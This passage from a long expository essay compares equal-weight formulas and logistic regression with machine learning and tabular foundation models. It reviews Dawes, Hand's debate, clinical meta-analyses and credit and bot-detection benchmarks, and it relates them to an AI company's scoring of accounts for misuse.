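These figures determine how much accuracy is lost. The best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with every feature, so any other weighted sum's correlation with the outcome equals its correlation with the best sum times the best sum's correlation with the outcome. If the best sum correlates with the outcome at 0.5 and another sum correlates with the best at 0.98, the other sum correlates with the outcome at 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. If the best weights are (10, 1, 1) and the features are uncorrelated, using equal weights instead lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.34.

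Simple formulas come close to the best ones because small changes to the best weights barely reduce accuracy. Statisticians call this the flat maximum. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows that the loss grows with the square of the error in a weight. If the best weight on a single standardised feature is 0.9 and the analyst uses 0.8, the mean squared error rises by 0.1², or 1% of the outcome's variance.

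Wainer extends this to k uncorrelated features whose best weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the analyst uses 0.5 for all of them, Wainer puts the expected loss at k/96 of the variance, but an averaging error makes this half the correct figure, k/48. With three features, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variance and equal weights about 75%, so the loss is still modest. But four such features would on average explain more than 100%, which is impossible, so the theorem applies only to very short formulas and unusually predictable outcomes, and the general formula for r is a better guide.

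### When the weights matter

Equal weights perform almost as well as the best ones if the analyst knows whether each feature raises or lowers the likelihood of misuse, the features overlap, and none of them dominates.

Getting a feature's direction wrong is the worst mistake, as the bottom row of the last table shows. Dawes requires that a higher value of each feature predict more of the outcome, whatever the values of the other features. Wainer advises dropping any feature whose direction is unknown.

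Simple formulas come closer to the best ones when their features are positively correlated, because the features can then stand in for one another. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the two sums correlate at only 0.5. Signals of different kinds of misuse could easily be negatively correlated, for example if few users attempt both hacking and romance scams. This is another reason to run a separate detector for each kind of harm.

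Equal weights do badly when one feature is much stronger than the rest. If the best weights are (10, 1, 1) and the features are uncorrelated, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.69 with the best formula's score, while the first feature alone has a correlation of 0.99. Hogarth and Karelaia analyze when a single variable, equal weights or regression should predict best. Two key factors are how much the features differ in predictive value and how strongly they correlate with each other. Bankruptcy seems to be a case where a single variable predicts best. Dawes reports that the ratio of assets to liabilities correctly classified 48 of 60 firms, or 80%, while loan officers given five ratios averaged 74%.

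"Equal" here means equal after standardising, which gives rarer signals more points. A yes-or-no signal present in 10% of accounts has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its presence raises a standardised score by 3.3 points. A signal present in 1% of accounts raises it by 10 points, three times as many. Simply counting signals, as Burgess did with parole factors, gives each signal the same number of points. A company that wants "equal weights" has to choose between these two methods, and the simple count may do considerably worse if a rare signal is also much stronger evidence.

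### Bias and variance

The flat maximum explains why equal weights lose little accuracy, but not how they can predict better than fitted weights, as they did with the students' grades. Explaining that requires distinguishing bias from variance. Bias is the error a method would still make with unlimited data, because its form is wrong. Variance is the error that comes from learning on one particular sample, since another sample would have given different weights.

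Suppose two uncorrelated, standardised features have best weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Together they explain 13% of the variance, which leaves 87% as noise. Equal weights of 0.25 miss each true weight by 0.05, so their bias costs 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 of the variance. Each number that an analyst estimates from n cases costs about another 0.87/n. Regression estimates two weights, while the equal-weights formula needs only their common size:

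- fitted weights lose about 1.74/n
- equal weights lose about 0.005 + 0.87/n

With 50 cases, the fitted weights lose 0.035 and the equal weights lose 0.022. With 1,000 cases, the losses are 0.002 and 0.006. The two losses are equal at about 174 cases, far above Dawes's 15 or 20 per feature. If the best weights are 0.45 and 0.05 instead, the fitted weights start to lose less than the equal weights before there are 20 cases in total. So no fixed number of cases per feature is right for every situation.

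This also explains why researchers in the 1970s disagreed about equal weights. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), whose results Wainer summarises, found that equal weights often predict new cases better than fitted ones and almost never do drastically worse. Because equal weights don't depend on the data, unusual cases cannot distort them. Einhorn and Hogarth did not recommend them when a large sample shows that the best weights differ, but Wainer recommended them even then, because the loss is small. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after finding in computer simulations that equal weights beat regression only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases.

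Newman, Einhorn and Hogarth have the stronger argument. A company with thousands of reliable labels gains no accuracy by ignoring them, though it would lose little.

Some methods compromise between fitted and equal weights. Ridge regression adds a small number to the diagonal of the correlation table before solving for the weights, which makes them less extreme. In Newman's simulations it always beat ordinary regression. In a blog post, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Gelman suggests pulling the weights towards one another rather than making them equal, though he had not tried it. He also quotes a study by Andreas Graefe of nine models for forecasting US elections. Equal weights cut the models' average error by 4%. An equal-weights formula with all the models' variables had 29% less error than the best single model, so most of the gain came from using more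 information.

Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018) treats equal weights as an extreme case of regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model can fit its data. Ordinary logistic regression on yes-or-no signals applies a similar limit by setting the weights of all interactions between signals to zero. Twenty signals form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Leaving these out creates bias if some of them matter, but it avoids the variance from estimating 1,330 more weights.

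### Where flexible models win

A simple sum can predict well even when the features interact. In one experiment that Dawes describes, researchers gave ellipses a value based on size, shape and greyness, using the formula ij + jk + ik. Every term in the formula is an interaction, yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated with the true value at 0.97. The sum worked because increasing any one feature always moved the value in the same direction.

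The same goes for misuse that requires several harmless-looking steps. If each step has its own column, an account that has taken all of them gets the highest total. The sum may badly understate how much more dangerous the full set of steps is than any part of it. Its probabilities would then be wrong, but its ranking could still be good.

A weighted sum fails when a feature raises suspicion in some accounts and lowers it in others. Suppose misuse occurs only in accounts that show exactly one of two common signals. Each signal alone may then have no predictive value, and no pair of weights can separate the accounts, but a small decision tree can separate them perfectly. A sum also fails when both very low and very high values of a feature are suspicious. An analyst who doesn't know about such a pattern won't add a column for it, so a flexible model will do better, given enough cases.

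In *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology"*, Holte (2006) compared always guessing the most common class with using decision trees that have one question or two in a row. On many of the 15 standard data sets he used, the first question brought most of the improvement in accuracy. But on four, the second clearly added more than the first. On one of those four, accuracy was 52% with guessing, 66% with one question and 87% with two.

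### Hand's argument that progress was partly an illusion

By the early 2000s researchers had produced many new classifiers, usually with evidence that each beat the older ones. The statistician David Hand doubted that these gains would hold up in practice. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he chose ten data sets at random and found the lowest published error rate for each. He compared these with the error rates of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that, like logistic regression, separates classes with weighted sums.

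On one data set, always guessing the largest class is wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3%, and the best method 1.4%. The linear method therefore achieves (76 − 8.3) / (76 − 1.4), or 91%, of the best method's improvement over guessing. Across the ten data sets, this share ranged from 85% to 100%.

Hand expected such diminishing returns, and he illustrated them with a formula for adding features. If each of d features correlates with the outcome at τ and with each other feature at ρ, together they explain this share of the variance:

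dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

With τ and ρ both at 0.5, one feature explains 25% of the variance, two explain 33%, three explain 37.5% and four explain 40%. Each feature predicts equally well alone, but later ones add less because they mostly repeat information in the earlier ones.

The other half of the argument is that the test data differ from the cases the classifier will be used on. Populations change, and in Hand's bank data a decision tree's early lead over a linear rule faded as the customers changed. A bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The definition of a bad customer may be arbitrary, since a bank could count someone as defaulting after three months of missed payments or after four. The cost of each kind of mistake may also be unknown.

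Labels can be wrong too. If 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, cases with a true probability of 1% will appear to have a probability of about 3% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%). Errors like these can easily be larger than the difference between two good classifiers. Hand thinks label errors hurt complex models more than simple ones, because the broad differences between classes tend to persist while the fine details change.

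### The replies

Jerome Friedman, a statistician who helped develop boosted trees, accepted most of Hand's premises but not the conclusion. In *Comment* (Friedman, 2006), he points out that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method in more than half of the ten data sets. In one data set, it achieved 91% of the possible improvement over random guessing but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. If a machine misreads twice as many postcodes, the post office pays twice as much to redirect the mail, regardless of how badly random guessing would have done. In *Rejoinder* (Hand, 2006), Hand agrees that both readings of the table are right but says he would not trust even a tenfold reduction in error rate, from 0.1% to 0.01%, if the population might shift slightly.

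For misuse detection, Friedman's measure is closer to what a company cares about, because each missed fraudster and each wrongly banned customer does harm. But error rates are a poor guide here. If 50 of 10,000 accounts misuse the service, as before, a classifier that flags 140 accounts and catches 40 of the 50 makes 110 errors, while flagging nobody makes only 50. Hand's calculation would give this useful classifier a score below zero.

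Friedman also objects that error rates hide the strengths of flexible models. A classifier minimises errors by picking the more likely class for each case, so one with poor probability estimates can do as well as one with good estimates. Better estimates matter when someone needs a ranking or a probability, as a company does when it reviews its most suspicious accounts first. Hand concedes that he used error rates despite criticising them, because most published comparisons used them, and that newer methods may rank cases better.

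Friedman and Hand disagree most about whether simplicity protects against change. Friedman argues that modern methods have a setting for how closely they fit the training data, so an analyst who expects change can turn it down. Older methods restrict the fit by a fixed amount that may be too much or too little, and ordinary logistic regression fails when there are more features than cases. Hand agrees, but replies that an analyst who doesn't know how far to turn the setting down has no reason to expect the modern method to do better. This is weaker than his original claim, and it makes the choice depend on whether the company can estimate how fast misuse changes, for instance by testing each model on data from months after those it was trained on.

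Stine (2006), in *Comment*, answers the example of diminishing returns with a counterexample. Four features each correlate equally with the outcome, but their errors cancel when added together. One feature explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three 24% and all four 100%. Stopping early can therefore be a mistake, but the counterexample doesn't support using a complex formula, because the perfect predictor is the plain sum of the four features. Stine also argues that "if we only look for simple models, then we will always find simple models," and his experience with real data is stronger evidence against Hand than the counterexample. A regression that he and a colleague used to predict bankruptcy did much worse without interactions.

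Unknown costs are a smaller problem than Hand suggests. Holte and a colleague developed cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost for every combination of error costs and base rate. If one classifier is better across the plausible range, the company can choose it without knowing the exact costs. Holte accepts that cost curves don't help when the features of the people within a class change.

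The reply from banking describes the situation closest to that of an AI company, which also has to predict what its customers will do. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, explains that lenders would profit from even a small gain in accuracy and regularly try new methods, but mostly keep using simple regressions. A model's oldest data may be three years old when it goes into use, so credit scorers look for relationships that will last. They tend to believe that the effects of single features are more stable than interactions, though Gayler gives no data for this belief. Because of the flat maximum, many formulas are about equally accurate, so lenders can choose the one most likely to stay accurate over time.

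Gayler suggests that lenders could combine the two kinds of model by fitting a linear formula first and then training a tree on the errors it leaves. The linear part would account for most of the prediction, so predictions would suffer less if the interactions in the tree stopped holding.

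## Logistic regression against machine learning on risk records

Hand and his critics argued over ten data sets. Medical researchers have since produced hundreds of direct comparisons, because papers that introduce a machine learning model often also fit a logistic regression to the same patients' data. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, gathered 71 such papers from January 2016 to August 2017. People who doubt that machine learning improves much on regression often cite this review.

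### The 2019 review of clinical studies

Most of the studies were small. The median paper had 1,250 patients and considered 19 predictors, such as age or a blood test, with 8 events per predictor. (An event is a patient in the rarer outcome group, such as one who died.) Christodoulou and colleagues extracted 282 comparisons from 58 of the papers, each between a logistic regression and a machine learning model. They checked each comparison for five design faults and rated its risk of bias as low only if it clearly had none of them.

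An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a gain from 0.95 to 0.97 is a bigger achievement than one from 0.70 to 0.72. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore compared AUCs on a log-odds scale, where logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The last column below converts their averages back to the AUC scale, assuming logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

| Comparisons | Average advantage of machine learning, in logit(AUC) | 95% interval | Machine learning's AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
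|---|---|---|---|
| All 282 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.81 |

In the fair comparisons, machine learning's average advantage over logistic regression was zero, but the interval around that estimate is fairly wide. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the interval for machine learning's average AUC runs from 0.71 to 0.78, and many hospitals or banks would pay for a gain of 0.03.

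The machine learning side also included some weak methods. The most common method was a single decision tree, which was used in 30 papers and did worse than the others. The next most common were random forests, which average many trees, then neural networks (nearly all with one hidden layer) and support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes. Boosted trees were not among these four.

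But the logistic regressions were basic too. Of the 71 papers, 63 did not mention whether interactions had been considered, and only seven checked whether a predictor's effect was curved. So the review mostly compared plain regressions with the machine learning of about 2016 on small medical data sets, and it is good evidence for those conditions.

### How a comparison can favour machine learning by accident

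The most common fault was in validation, the step where researchers measure accuracy on patients the model has not seen. In 48 of the 71 papers, this step was unclear or possibly biased for at least one method. Some researchers chose the model's settings or predictors using all the patients, including the test patients.

This mistake helps flexible models more because they have more settings to tune. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a neural network, all with a true AUC of 0.75, and chance moves each measured AUC by a standard deviation of 0.03. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will have a measured AUC of about 0.81 on average. A plain logistic regression with the same true AUC has no settings to tune, so it is tested only once and its measured AUC averages 0.75. In practice, all the versions are tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated and the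 inflation is smaller, but it still favors the neural network.

The other four faults are differences in how researchers treated the two methods:

- They selected predictors beforehand for one method but not for the other.
- They handled continuous measurements differently, for instance by giving the regression only "under 65" or "65 and over" and the random forest the exact age.
- They gave the two methods different predictors.
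- They corrected for a rare outcome, for instance by discarding patients without it, for only one method.

These faults probably created much of the advantage in the high-risk group, but they may not have created all of it. Christodoulou and colleagues also put a comparison in that group when the paper was merely unclear, and the papers in the two groups may have had different kinds of data. Settling the question would require rerunning the faulty comparisons properly on the same patients.

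### Clinical evidence since then

A 2025 meta-analysis in *BMC Cardiovascular Disorders* compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting outcomes of percutaneous coronary intervention, in which doctors widen a narrowed heart artery from the inside. Machine learning had higher pooled AUCs for outcomes including death, bleeding and kidney injury, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias. This fits the 2019 pattern of an apparent advantage in faulty studies. The methods may still differ, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when the studies vary a lot.

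A benchmark, in which one team runs every method on the same data under the same rules, avoids most of these problems. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) is one such benchmark on hospital records. On two large collections of intensive care records, boosted trees were consistently among the better methods, while several neural networks designed or adapted for tables ranked below logistic regression. On 12 smaller data sets, tabular foundation models did well without any tuning.

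"Machine learning" is too broad a category for this question, because one complex classifier can beat logistic regression and another lose to it on the same intensive care patients. An average over all of them, like the one in the 2019 review, understates the performance a company would get by picking a good one.

### Reoffending and life outcomes

Two well-known cases from social science seem to support simple formulas even more strongly. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Using records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, they counted a prediction as correct if it matched whether the person was arrested again within two years.

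COMPAS predicted rearrest correctly 65.4% of the time. A logistic regression with seven features was right 66.6% of the time, and one with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right 66.8% of the time. A support vector machine with the same seven features, which could fit curves and interactions, was right 65.2% of the time. Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested would have been right about 55% of the time.

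The company behind COMPAS replied that its risk score uses only six inputs. Dressel and Farid had mentioned the 137 items on its questionnaire, but most of those serve other purposes. If the company is right, the study compared one short formula with another, and only the support vector machine tests whether complexity helps. That test used one flexible method and seven features, most of them about the person's criminal record, so there were few complex patterns to find.

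Dressel and Farid also found that untrained people recruited online predicted about as well as COMPAS. Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated that experiment and found that people did worse when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right, and that formulas predicted better than people when both had more information. Judges rarely get such feedback, so these results support using formulas over human judgment, but they are little help in choosing which formula to use.

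The Fragile Families Challenge was a better test of complex models. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000, collected from the child's birth to age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

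The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variance in hardship and grades and about 5% in the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four variables: three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 entries did only somewhat better, and its lead is probably an overestimate because the winner of a large contest is partly lucky.

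The contest arguably put flexible models at a disadvantage, since it had about three variables for every family and the teams could train on only half of the families. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had failed. They blamed having too few families to learn from, as well as events and relationships that the surveys had missed. More families would fix only the first problem. The contest therefore shows that complexity adds little when a dataset has many columns, few rows and a lot of noise, but it doesn't show that this holds for a table with a million rows.

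### Broad benchmarks and what a rank conceals

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that gives every method a fair test. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They then ran 16 methods. For each method that needed tuning, they tried up to 200 settings and chose among them without using the test data. This guards against the main fault in the clinical papers.

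Logistic regression did badly in TabArena, which ranks methods with Elo ratings based on how often one method beats another. For outcomes that are numbers rather than classes, TabArena used linear regression instead. The best version of these linear models had a rating of 919, against 1,569 for the top neural network, which means the network should win on about 98% of data sets. Only the nearest-neighbours method, which copies the labels of similar cases, rated lower.

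An Elo rating counts a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.1, so the table below gives AUCs for eight of the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Every method was tuned and combined over several settings. LightGBM is a popular boosted-tree method. The explainable boosting machine is between the two extremes because it adds up a learned curve for each feature and some interactions between pairs of features.

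| What the model predicts | Rows | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat blood donation | 748 | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Bad credit, Germany | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Default on home-equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Default on credit cards, Taiwan | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
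| Company bankruptcy, Poland | 5,910 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Customers leaving a company | 5,000 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Accepting a coupon in a car | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 |

In the first four rows, the AUC gap between logistic regression and LightGBM is at most 0.016, and logistic regression is ahead on blood donation. The AUCs for the two smallest data sets vary by 0.02 to 0.03 from one test split to another, so differences there mean little. In the last four rows, the gap ranges from 0.04 to 0.11, and a gap of 0.11 is too large to dismiss as an illusion.

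The middle column helps explain the large gaps. On card defaults, bankruptcy and departing customers, the explainable boosting machine matches LightGBM or comes within 0.001 of it. So logistic regression fell behind there because it lacked curves or a few interactions between pairs of features, not because the data required a deep combination of dozens of features. An analyst who knew which curves and interactions to add could probably have closed most of the gap by hand. On the coupon data, the explainable boosting machine closes only about two thirds of the gap, which suggests more complicated interactions.

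TabArena does not test how well methods predict later cases from earlier ones, a limit that matters for Hand's argument. Erickson and colleagues kept only data sets where it makes sense to split the rows at random, and dropped 68 otherwise suitable ones that needed a split by time or by group.

### Tabular foundation models

Logistic regression has traditionally had an advantage on small data sets, where flexible models overfit. Tabular foundation models could reduce that advantage because most of their learning happens in pretraining, before they are applied to the small data set.

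Developers first generate millions of artificial tables, each from its own randomly chosen rules about how the columns affect one another. They hide some of the labels in each table and train a neural network to predict them from the remaining rows. If D stands for the labelled rows, x for the features of a new row and y for its true label, training minimises the average of

−log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true label. To use the finished network, an analyst supplies a real table of labelled cases and the new case, and the network returns a probability in one pass. Its weights do not change, and there is usually nothing to tune.

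Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one of the strongest of these models. The network summarises each column, compresses each row into a list of numbers, and then compares the new row with all the labelled ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the last step amounts to

p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

where each y is 1 or 0 and the weights α are positive and sum to 1. A labelled case gets a large weight if the network considers it similar to the new case. The prediction is therefore a weighted vote of past cases, and the pretraining determines what counts as similar. In the terms of bias and variance, the pretraining replaces much of what a flexible model would otherwise have to estimate from a small sample.

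Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN-3, reports that one pass of the model beats every other method on TabArena, including tuned combinations of many models. A version that uses more computation leads all methods outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, which corresponds to winning on about three data sets in four. Prior Labs has tested the model on tables of up to a million rows with 200 features, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 features. On TabArena, TabPFN-3 ranks far above logistic regression, since the linear models were already next to last. Measuring the difference in AUC requires a comparison that includes both.

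### Thirty-three methods on loan defaults

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods for predicting which borrowers would default, using 14 sets of loan records. This is a demanding test of the simple formula, logistic regression, because lenders have relied on it for decades.

| Method | Rank by AUC | AUC | Adjusted average precision | Log loss (lower is better) |
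|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.378 | 0.389 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 5 | 0.750 | 0.352 | 0.414 |
| Logistic regression | 27 | 0.715 | 0.268 | 0.446 |

Logistic regression came 27th, and TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 data sets. Given pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who did not, TabPFN-3 would rank about 76 pairs in 100 correctly and logistic regression about 71. The rank of 27th makes the difference sound larger than it is, partly because more than 20 methods have AUCs between 0.72 and 0.76.

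The gap in average precision is more impressive, with TabPFN-3's figure 41% higher. This measure averages precision over many possible thresholds, rescaled here so that random ranking gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. It matters more than AUC to anyone who will act only on the highest-scoring cases. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Converted back into a typical probability, it is 64% for logistic regression, 66% for CatBoost and 68% for TabPFN-3.

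These results conflict less with the 2019 review than they appear to. On the log-odds scale that Christodoulou and colleagues used, CatBoost's lead over logistic regression is about 0.18, right at the edge of their interval for fair comparisons. The review found no average advantage for machine learning, but its estimate was not precise enough to rule out a lead as large as CatBoost's. TabPFN-3's lead of about 0.26 falls outside the interval, but no such model existed when the 71 papers appeared.

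Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. First, Baesens and colleagues gave logistic regression standardised measurements and fitted only straight-line effects, whereas credit scorers commonly cut measurements such as income into bands, which lets a regression follow a curve. The 14 data sets include the Taiwanese card data, on which curves and paired interactions were enough to close the gap in TabArena. Second, the test cases came from the same period as the training cases, so the comparison doesn't test the lenders' main reason for keeping simple models, which is that they expect them to last.

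Baesens and colleagues also removed defaulters from six of the larger data sets to see what happens when the outcome becomes rare. These are the AUCs with default settings:

| Share of borrowers who default | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

When few defaulters remain in the data, CatBoost loses its whole lead over logistic regression, while TabPFN-3 keeps a lead of about 0.03. Boosted trees have to split those defaulters into ever smaller groups, whereas a regression only has to estimate one weight per feature.

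In the benchmark on hospital records, however, foundation models got worse quickly as outcomes became rarer and features more varied. That benchmark used TabPFN version 2, an older model that ranks well below TabPFN-3 on the loan data, and intensive care records contain many more irrelevant measurements than loan applications do. Either difference could explain why the two sets of results conflict. A foundation model that does well on one kind of table may not do well on another.

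### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

On the loan data, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but predicted too few defaults in all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. CatBoost tended to predict too many, by 1.3 points. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average because the standard fitting method makes its average predicted probability equal the observed rate in the training data. TabPFN-3 still had the best log loss, so its probabilities were better overall despite being too low on average.

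Researchers using real records can see whether an event happened, but not what the person's true risk was. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, therefore simulated patients whose true risks were known. He registered the analysis, including the rules for declaring a winner, before the main run. He compared three foundation models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with a logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few. The 48 main scenarios combined four shapes of relationship between features and risk, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and samples from 200 to 3,000 patients.

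The main measure was the average distance between predicted and true risk along a smoothed curve. TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each counted as equivalent to logistic regression in 44 of the 48 scenarios. In the other four, TabPFN-3.5 was better in all of them, and Mitra-v2 was better in two and had no clear result in two. TabICLv2 counted as equivalent in 40, better in four and worse in four. The foundation models did better than logistic regression only in scenarios with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, which gives about six events per sample.

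With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, logistic regression was overconfident, overstating high risks and understating low ones. Its median calibration slope was about 0.72 to 0.75, where 1 is ideal, so the true log-odds varied only about three quarters as much as the predicted ones. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 across samples of 200 and 500 patients.

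Larger samples improved every model, but less than one might hope. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk, calibration intercept and calibration slope were all close to ideal. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, only 35% to 50% of samples produced a weakly calibrated model for logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2. For TabICLv2, the share was 1% to 3%. It predicted an average risk of about 2.4% when the true average was 3%, and much of its miscalibration came from a single setting, preset by its developers, that makes predictions more extreme.

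Ebrahim's title makes foundation models look slightly worse than his results do. His margin for calling models "equivalent" was so wide that even a perfect model would have counted as equivalent to logistic regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. He also ran 1,000 randomly drawn designs, and the foundation models were clearly better calibrated than logistic regression in 25% to 38% of them and clearly worse in none. On this evidence, the better foundation models are at least as well calibrated as a careful logistic regression, though they don't guarantee correct probabilities.

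None of the models performed well when Ebrahim applied them to real patients from a population with a different event rate. Adjusting the predictions with outcomes from 500 local patients largely fixed the problem. In the simulations, though, adjusting an already reasonable model with only 100 patients made it worse.

### When logistic regression keeps up

**Sample size** affects how logistic regression compares with machine learning. In another test, Baesens and colleagues cut nine loan data sets down to as few as 100 rows. With 750 rows, CatBoost and logistic regression nearly tied, with AUCs of 0.677 and 0.673. On the six larger data sets with a 15% default rate, CatBoost's AUC was 0.054 higher. Boosted trees need many rows to outperform logistic regression. But TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700 with 750 rows, so a small sample is no longer a good reason to assume that logistic regression is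 the best choice.

A large **number of features** doesn't by itself favour machine learning. Christodoulou and colleagues found 23 comparisons with more than 100 features, and machine learning's AUC was a median of 0.005 lower than logistic regression's, even though all 23 were at high risk of bias. The Fragile Families teams had thousands of features and gained little from them. Extra features help a flexible model only if there are enough records to determine which ones matter.

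Noise narrows the gap between logistic regression and machine learning, because no method can predict outcomes that depend on later chance events. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest this as one reason machine learning does much better at recognising handwriting than at predicting illness. But a low AUC doesn't prove that the remaining error is all noise. On the Taiwanese card data, logistic regression scored 0.745, while models that allowed for curves and interactions reached 0.785.

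An analyst can test for curves and interactions by fitting a plain logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine and boosted trees to the same rows. If all three perform equally well, the plain regression is enough. If the explainable boosting machine matches the boosted trees and both outperform the regression, splitting variables into bands and adding a few interactions to the regression may recover most of the difference. There is a strong case for a model that nobody can write out as a sum of simple parts only when the boosted trees outperform both of the others.

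The last condition is **tuning effort**. On TabArena's bank marketing data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.748. A random forest had a lower AUC with default settings (0.726) but a higher one after tuning (0.761), so a researcher who tried only the default forest would have reported another result in favor of the simple formula. Foundation models largely remove the need for tuning. TabPFN-3 ranked first on the loan data with its default settings, even though the other models each got 20 rounds of tuning.

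## Applying the finding to accounts: better signals or a more complex formula

After reading the hospital and loan studies, an AI company might decide that logistic regression is good enough for scoring its accounts. That inference needs five premises:

1. A modest set of features carries the evidence of misuse.
2. The labels on past accounts are sound.
3. Future accounts resemble past ones.
4. Users do not react to the score.
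5. The account is the right unit to score.

If all five are true, a table of accounts is much like a table of patients, and logistic regression should find misuse nearly as well as a complex classifier. It may still be somewhat less accurate, as it was compared with TabPFN-3 on all 14 sets of loan records.

Hospital records come close to satisfying all five conditions. Doctors already know many of the measurements that matter, and hospitals rarely make mistakes in recording whether a patient died. Next year's patients will mostly have the same illnesses as this year's. Patients have little reason to fake a blood test, and each row of the data is one person. An AI company, by contrast, knows the true status of only some of its accounts. People who misuse the service change their methods, sometimes to avoid a ban, and one person can open several accounts.

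If a premise is false, the company loses its reason to expect simple and complex formulas to perform about equally well, but that doesn't mean it needs a complex classifier. If the labels are wrong, for example, both kinds of formula learn the wrong thing.

The premise about features matters most for the choice of formula. If the evidence lies in complicated combinations of many features, a complex classifier can use it and a plain logistic regression can't. But if the evidence is missing from the table because it is in the text of the conversations or in the links between accounts, no formula can use it, and the company needs better signals.

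No published study appears to compare logistic regression with complex classifiers on the accounts of an AI service. The closest evidence comes from Twitter, a bank, Facebook and a security company, and from studies that classify single prompts.

### Changing the features and changing the formula

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, varied both the features and the formula on the same 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. Twelve features came from the text of the account's biography and one of its posts, such as the length and the number of links. Another 24 described the account's history and profile, such as its age, its number of followers and whether it had a verified badge. These are the AUCs:

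| Features | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.719 | 0.830 |
| History and profile | 0.951 | 0.977 |
| Both | 0.953 | 0.981 |

Replacing the text features with the history features raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.232. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest on the history features added only 0.026. Logistic regression on the history features also easily outperformed the random forest on the text features.

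The smaller gain still matters by Friedman's measure, which counts errors. On the history features, logistic regression misclassified 10.7% of the accounts and the random forest 7.6%, so a company that stopped at logistic regression would give up a 29% reduction in errors.

The data probably make the history features look more useful than they are. Nearly half of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and people labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles, which show many of the same features. The text features were also crude, so their poor results don't mean that text contains little evidence. An AI service has no follower counts, and much of the misuse happens in the text.

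### Links between accounts at Capital One and Facebook

A bank's fraud team has a problem more like an AI company's, because fraud is rare and fraudsters adapt. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025) studies thieves who get into customers' accounts at Capital One, an American bank, and try to move money. The bank uses boosted trees to score each session in which someone attempts a risky transaction. Its engineers had also tried ordinary neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. With the same features and time limits, these only matched the boosted trees.

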